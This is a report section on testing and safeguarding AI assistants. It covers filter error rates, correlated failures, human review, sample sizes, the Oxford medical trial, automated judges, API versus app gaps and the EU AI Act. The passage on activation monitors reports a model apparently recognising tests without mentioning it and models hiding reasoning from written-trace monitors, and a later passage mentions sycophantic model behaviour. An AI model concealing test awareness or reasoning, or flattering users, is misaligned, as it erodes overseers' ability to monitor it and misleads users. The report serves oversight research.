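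The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct wording. Without retrieval, the average fell from 23.0 for complete questions to 19.0 in conversation. With retrieval, it fell from 43.6 to 38.5, a relative loss of 11.7%, even though the search used all the user's messages so far. When the search used only the latest message, the relative loss was 16.3%. Retrieval made answers much better in both settings, but scores still fell when a question was spread over several turns.

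Part of the loss came from the search. A standard keyword method found 46% of the supporting passages when given the original question, but only 19% when given the same facts in conversational wording in a single message. The rest came from the language models. Even when the complete and conversational versions had both retrieved every supporting passage, answers in conversation scored 11.6 points lower.

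Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, although the variation between its runs nearly doubled. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores overall but lost 5.4 points, so skill on complete questions did not predict robustness in conversation. Restating the user's earlier messages in a final turn recovered 92–123% of the loss for three retrieval methods and 7–39% for the other four. The three methods all start by using a language model to pick out names or keywords. Developers who expect long conversations have good reason to choose a method that does this.

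Retrieved documents bring their own slants, and they can also upset a filter, as they did in the tests by She and colleagues.

### Filters when harm is rare

Filters are meant to stop harmful requests and replies that get past the model's own training. No filter can enforce every policy exactly, and error rates can differ between groups of users. Even a filter with equal error rates across groups has a problem when harm is rare.

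Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter flags 95% of harmful messages and 0.5% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for a million messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flagged messages, or about 2%, are harmful. The false alarm rate is low, but it applies to ten thousand times as many messages as the detection rate does. On a test set in which half the messages are harmful, more than 99% of the same filter's flags would be right, so a developer who tested it that way could greatly overestimate how often its flags are right in use.

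How the system responds to a flag should therefore depend on the harm. Blocking 5,000 innocent messages to stop 95 harmful ones may be justified for instructions on making a weapon, but hardly for rude jokes. The system can also respond more gently, for example by asking the user what the information is for.

A slower, more accurate second filter can check just the flagged messages. If it upholds the flags on 90% of the harmful messages and 2% of the harmless ones, about 186 flags remain and 46% of them are correct. However, about 14 harmful messages now get through instead of 5. The 2% is probably too low, because a harmless message that one filter has wrongly flagged is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by another.

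The 95% detection rate is also an average over a set of harmful messages, so it overstates the protection against an attacker who keeps rewording a request.

### Components that fail together

When all the components of a system have to work, their success rates multiply. Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes 95% of questions correctly, a search program finds the right document for 90% of those, and a language model correctly answers 90% of the questions for which the right document was found. The system then answers 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%, of all questions correctly. This calculation assumes that no later stage repairs an earlier error, which is often too pessimistic, since a language model can guess many misheard words from context.

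Shared weaknesses make a chain of components fail less often than independent ones would, but they make a backup less effective. Two chained stages that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed 81% of the time if their failures are independent, and 90% of the time if they always fail on the same requests. The failures that remain are more concentrated, so if the recogniser and the language model both handle a dialect badly, its speakers get most of them.

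In a backup, shared weaknesses defeat the purpose. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful messages and either one can block a message, independent filters together miss 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. With a correlation of r between their misses, the joint rate is

0.05² + r × 0.05 × 0.95.

At a correlation of 0.5, the filters together miss 2.6% of harmful messages, ten times as many as independent filters would. The second filter still adds its own false alarms.

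Filters trained on similar data are likely to miss many of the same messages, because a kind of message absent from one training set is probably absent from the other. Components built on the same language model can also share errors, as the two voice systems that Billa compared did. A developer who adds a second filter should therefore measure how many of the first filter's misses it catches, because that number is hard to infer from its overall accuracy. Filters that use different evidence should share fewer blind spots, for example if one checks the text of a reply and the other checks the account's past behaviour.

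### Monitors that read internal activity

The language model's internal activity is another source of evidence. As a model processes text, it represents the text and its own intermediate work as long lists of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe such a list in words and another to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt list is accurate, so the description has to contain information about the original numbers.

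Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed that the model had apparently recognised some tests without mentioning it. They can also show that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation from context, which could help explain unequal treatment when neither the user nor the reply mentions the trait. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and a fluent description may be wrong. The researchers therefore checked important cases with other methods.

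Such monitors are becoming more important because the alternative, reading a model's written reasoning, may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team said in December 2026 that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

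They may still be useful as a second check if they catch what text filters miss, but how often they do is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

### Handing over to a person

A monitor's alarm can trigger an automatic safeguard or a review by a person. People are slow and expensive, so the system can pass only some conversations to them. Let p be the chance that the system's reply is wrong, q the chance that the person's is, L the loss from a wrong reply, and h the cost of the person's time. Handing a conversation to a person is worthwhile when (p − q) × L is greater than h.

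Suppose the system is wrong about a drug interaction 5% of the time and a pharmacist 1% of the time. If a mistake costs $1,000 on average and the pharmacist's time costs $10, handing the question to the pharmacist saves $40 in expected harm, which is more than it costs. If a mistake costs $50, it saves only $2 and isn't worth the $10. The saving also depends on the person's error rate, q. The close match between GPT-4o and individual physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity* suggests that a person is not always the safer choice.

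The number of flags can make review impractical. At two minutes each, the 5,095 flags in the filter example would take about 170 hours to review, or a full day's work for 21 people. A reviewer would see more than 50 harmless messages for every harmful one and might start approving messages out of habit. The second filter would cut the work to about six hours, but it would let more harmful messages through.

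How well a handover works also depends on what the reviewer receives. A reviewer who sees only an automatic summary misses whatever it leaves out. Reading the whole conversation takes longer and exposes more of the user's private life. In an emergency, placing the user in a queue may be worse than replying immediately with a crisis line number.

People are most useful in rare, serious cases where they have information the system lacks or can do something it can't, such as phoning a relative. They are much less likely to catch a bias that shows only across many conversations.

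## Testing with samples, simulations and real people

After repairing a system, a developer needs to know how often it still fails and whether it fails more often for some users than for others. Nobody can check every possible conversation, so the developer has to test a sample. The sample's size and source determine what the results can show.

### What a sample can show

Suppose testers review 3,000 conversations chosen at random from real use and find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^3,000. That probability is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, after n conversations without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

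A service with ten million conversations could still have 10,000 failures within that 0.1% limit. One failure among the original 3,000 conversations would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million conversations without a failure.

Comparing two groups takes more data. If their failure rates are p and q, testers need about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

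conversations from each group. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 3% rate therefore takes about 3,800 conversations per group. Telling 0.2% from 0.3% takes about 39,000, although the worse-served group has 50% more failures in both cases. Matched-pair tests can need far fewer, because both groups get the same requests.

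### When the numbers mislead

These calculations don't cover conversations that the sample leaves out. If the testers skip a language that accounts for 1% of use, and the system fails in half of the conversations in that language, the overall failure rate is at least 0.5%, five times the limit that the clean test seemed to establish. A larger sample from the same source would not reveal the problem.

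Repeated scripts can make a sample look larger than it is. If 3,000 test conversations come from running 30 scripts 100 times each, and every script either always succeeds or always fails, the testers have only 30 independent results. If none of the 30 scripts fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% at 95% confidence.

The judge, whether a person or a program, also makes mistakes. If it misses half of all failures, finding none in 3,000 conversations shows only that the failure rate is below 0.2%. False alarms make groups harder to compare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures but also marks 5% of good conversations as failures. Groups with true failure rates of 2% and 3% then appear to have rates of 6.5% and 7.25%, and detecting this smaller gap takes almost 18,000 conversations per group. If the judge wrongly marks 6% of one group's good conversations and 5% of the other's,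 two groups with the same true failure rate appear to differ by about one point, and more data only makes that false difference look more certain.

Even accurate judges can report very different failure rates if they apply different standards. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed.

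Finally, a test measures one version of a system at one time. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When they retested the model offered under the same name two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on how test scores relate to real use comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people decide what to do about their symptoms.

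Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate. The researchers then had 1,298 adults in the UK play the patient. They randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

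When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

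Information was lost both on the way from the participant to the model and on the way back. The table shows the first loss.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out symptoms that mattered. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

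The second loss was larger. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

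Two participants were given a scenario about bleeding around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between very similar messages. However, only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign. That detail was some reason to answer differently, but the first message was alarming enough that the model should at least have asked how the headache began.

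Some of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and a model working alone may well have listed more conditions than the participants did. The participants were also acting, so they lacked the fear and first-hand knowledge of someone who is really ill. But neither point explains why people with a model did no better than the control group, who played the same patients and were scored the same way.

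### Exams and simulated patients

Neither of the usual substitutes for human participants predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

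The researchers also repeated the trial in 300 conversations with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right action in 57.3%. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. The 300 conversations therefore contained little more information about this choice than 30 would have.

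Simulated patients were also poor at showing which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients chose the right action ten points more often, real participants did so only two to three points more often. The two groups' success at naming conditions showed no visible relationship. These estimates are rough because each model had only ten scenarios, and a moderate relationship remains possible. It is much clearer that the simulations overestimated how well people do on average. Many of the experiments on long conversations also used simulated users, so their scores may be too high as well.

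### What newer models might change

The trial collected its data from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. A current model would probably do better on the scenarios without a user, but medical knowledge was not the main problem. A model could reduce the two losses by asking about missing symptoms and giving a single clear recommendation. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

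Later papers discuss what medical tests should measure. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that evaluations usually start after someone has turned the problem into a well-formed question. This is consistent with the incomplete first messages in the Oxford trial. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test's format causes some apparent failures to judge urgency. If so, format could make a model look worse than it is, whereas exam questions made the Oxford models look better.

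Two randomised trials from January 2026 tested chatbots with narrower jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied one that helps when patients move from primary care to a specialist. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied one designed with the community it serves. Neither trial can show whether a general-purpose assistant now helps people at home, because a purpose-built chatbot can guide the conversation in ways that a general one usually doesn't. Repeating the Oxford trial with current models would test that directly.

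### Automated judges

Developers often use automated judges to grade test conversations, but factors unrelated to quality can sway the verdicts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better of two replies, then swapped their order. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time, and most of its inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever reply came first. Other judges they tested were easily fooled by replies padded with repetition. These models are old, but testers still have reason to run each comparison in both orders and to use a judge from a different developer than the model it grades.

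In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested automated judges on more natural material. They hired professional script writers to write conversations about everyday matters such as choosing a phone or following a recipe. The labelled set contains 800 conversations, averaging about 11 messages each. At each point, a model generated the next message from the conversation so far. Five people then compared it with the script writer's version, without knowing which was which, and rated whether it was a reasonable continuation. This produced 153,578 human labels.

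Neither single automated judges nor older measures based on overlapping words reliably predicted human ratings. Combining several judges raised the correlation with those ratings by about 30%. The absolute gain may be small, since a 30% improvement on a correlation of 0.4 would give only 0.52.

The design also doesn't test how models recover from their own earlier mistakes, because every model continued a conversation that a professional had written up to that point. The experiments with split instructions showed that models often recover badly from such mistakes.

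People's ratings are an imperfect standard too. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two research assistants graded the same replies for behaviour such as flattery or reinforcing delusions, and their scores correlated at only 0.41. If their errors were independent, even a perfect judge of whatever both were responding to would correlate with each grader at no more than about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41). GPT-5, acting as judge, agreed with each assistant more than the assistants agreed with each other. But agreement with people does not rule out biases that the judge shares with them.

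When a judge's error rates are known from a sample that people have graded carefully, testers can correct for them. If the judge catches a share t of failures and wrongly marks a share f of good conversations, the true failure rate is

(observed rate − f)/(t − f).

With the earlier figures of 80% and 5%, an observed rate of 6.5% corresponds to a true rate of 2%. The correction works only if t and f are the same in the new conversations as in the graded sample. A judge that misreads a dialect has different error rates for speakers of that dialect, so testers need a graded sample from each group they want to compare.

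### Voting answers and the access route

Testers also have to decide how to access the system. Most researchers use a developer interface, or API, which lets a program query a model directly. Ordinary users go through an app, where the developer may add hidden instructions, filters and other components.

Developers sometimes reject test results because of how the testers accessed the model. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported in 2024 that about half of the answers several models gave about voting were inaccurate. Meta dismissed the results because the testers had used developer interfaces.

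Testers can address this objection by repeating their questions in the app, but they need enough answers for a reliable comparison. Telling an error rate of 33% from one of 25% takes about 500 answers by each route, according to the formula for comparing two groups. With far fewer answers, the two routes could show similar error rates even if the app's safeguards made a useful difference.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot apps, within seconds of each other and with memory turned off. All seven scored higher through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

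The gap was much larger on some tests of bias and sycophancy. One test presents a personal conflict from each side in turn and counts how often the model supports the narrator both times. By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 28.4 points more sycophantic in the app than through the API. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). A company that used API scores to decide between them could choose the wrong one for its app users.

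Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions to their API requests. The API's answers then varied about as much as the apps' did, but the average absolute gap in accuracy between the two only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The researchers could not confirm that each app ran the same model as the API, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models.

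Models sometimes behave better in an app than through the API. Kirgis and colleagues held 20-turn conversations through both routes and found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. It also referred users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. GPT-5, however, behaved slightly worse in the app. The study had only 14 conversations per model on each route, but together with the larger study, its results suggest that no fixed correction can turn an API score into an app score.

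de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, ran into the same difficulty. In June 2026 they collected 2,400 answers from six chatbots about voting in ten US states, using APIs for five of the chatbots and entering the questions by hand for Meta's. On ordinary voter questions in English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, the figures were 55% and 18%. The 16-point language gap is far too large to be chance, since about 140 answers per language would be enough to detect it and the test had 900. The gap also appeared in all six chatbots, whichever route the researchers used. The ranking of the chatbots is less secure, because each question ran only once and Meta's answers came by a different route.

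Even a test in the app may not match what a particular voter sees, because the researchers used fresh accounts, while real users have earlier conversations and stored memories. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research at MIT on this variation, which the MIT researchers said was too early to support firm conclusions.

### Monitoring after release

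Once a system is in use, its developer can check a random sample of real conversations instead of guessing what users will ask. Suppose the failure rate has long been 2% and an update raises it to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the developer must review about 1,750 conversations, which takes less than two days at 1,000 a day. If the update harms only a group that accounts for 1% of conversations, the daily sample contains about ten of that group's conversations, and collecting 1,750 takes almost six months. A developer who wants to protect small groups therefore has to sample their conversations more heavily. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. A daily test at the 5% significance level will produce one about every 20 days even if nothing has changed.

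Users' complaints and ratings can reveal problems that a random sample misses, but mainly problems that users notice. For example, OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed only that people liked it.

Some failures also can't be seen in any single reply. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, studied conversations in which the system takes the wrong steps, although each message may be fluent and plausible. In one example, a user wants to view a flat, and the system says the viewing is booked before asking which flat.

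To test ways of detecting this, the researchers simulated 2,134 correct conversations and replayed each one 16 times with an instruction that made the system go wrong from a chosen point. They compared groups of these faulty conversations with the correct ones. Three automatic measures usually ranked the groups correctly by how early they had gone wrong, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. A company could use such a measure to check whether an update has changed how conversations proceed. However, these faults came from explicit instructions, and gradual changes in a real system may be harder to detect.

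### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act will make some of this testing a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, deciding who gets credit, and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Article 10 requires providers to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also look for and take steps to prevent biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

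Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, including resistance to people who try to manipulate it. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. Article 72 also requires providers to monitor systems in use, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents.

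The Act sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum sample size. Providers will have to work out what "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" mean for their systems, with help from technical standards. Two providers could therefore run very different tests and both claim to comply.

These duties do not cover most everyday use of a general-purpose assistant, because the high-risk rules depend largely on what a provider intends its system to do. A hospital chatbot sold for sorting emergency patients is covered, but a general assistant does not become high-risk just because someone asks it about a headache. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which include adversarial testing.

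The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).
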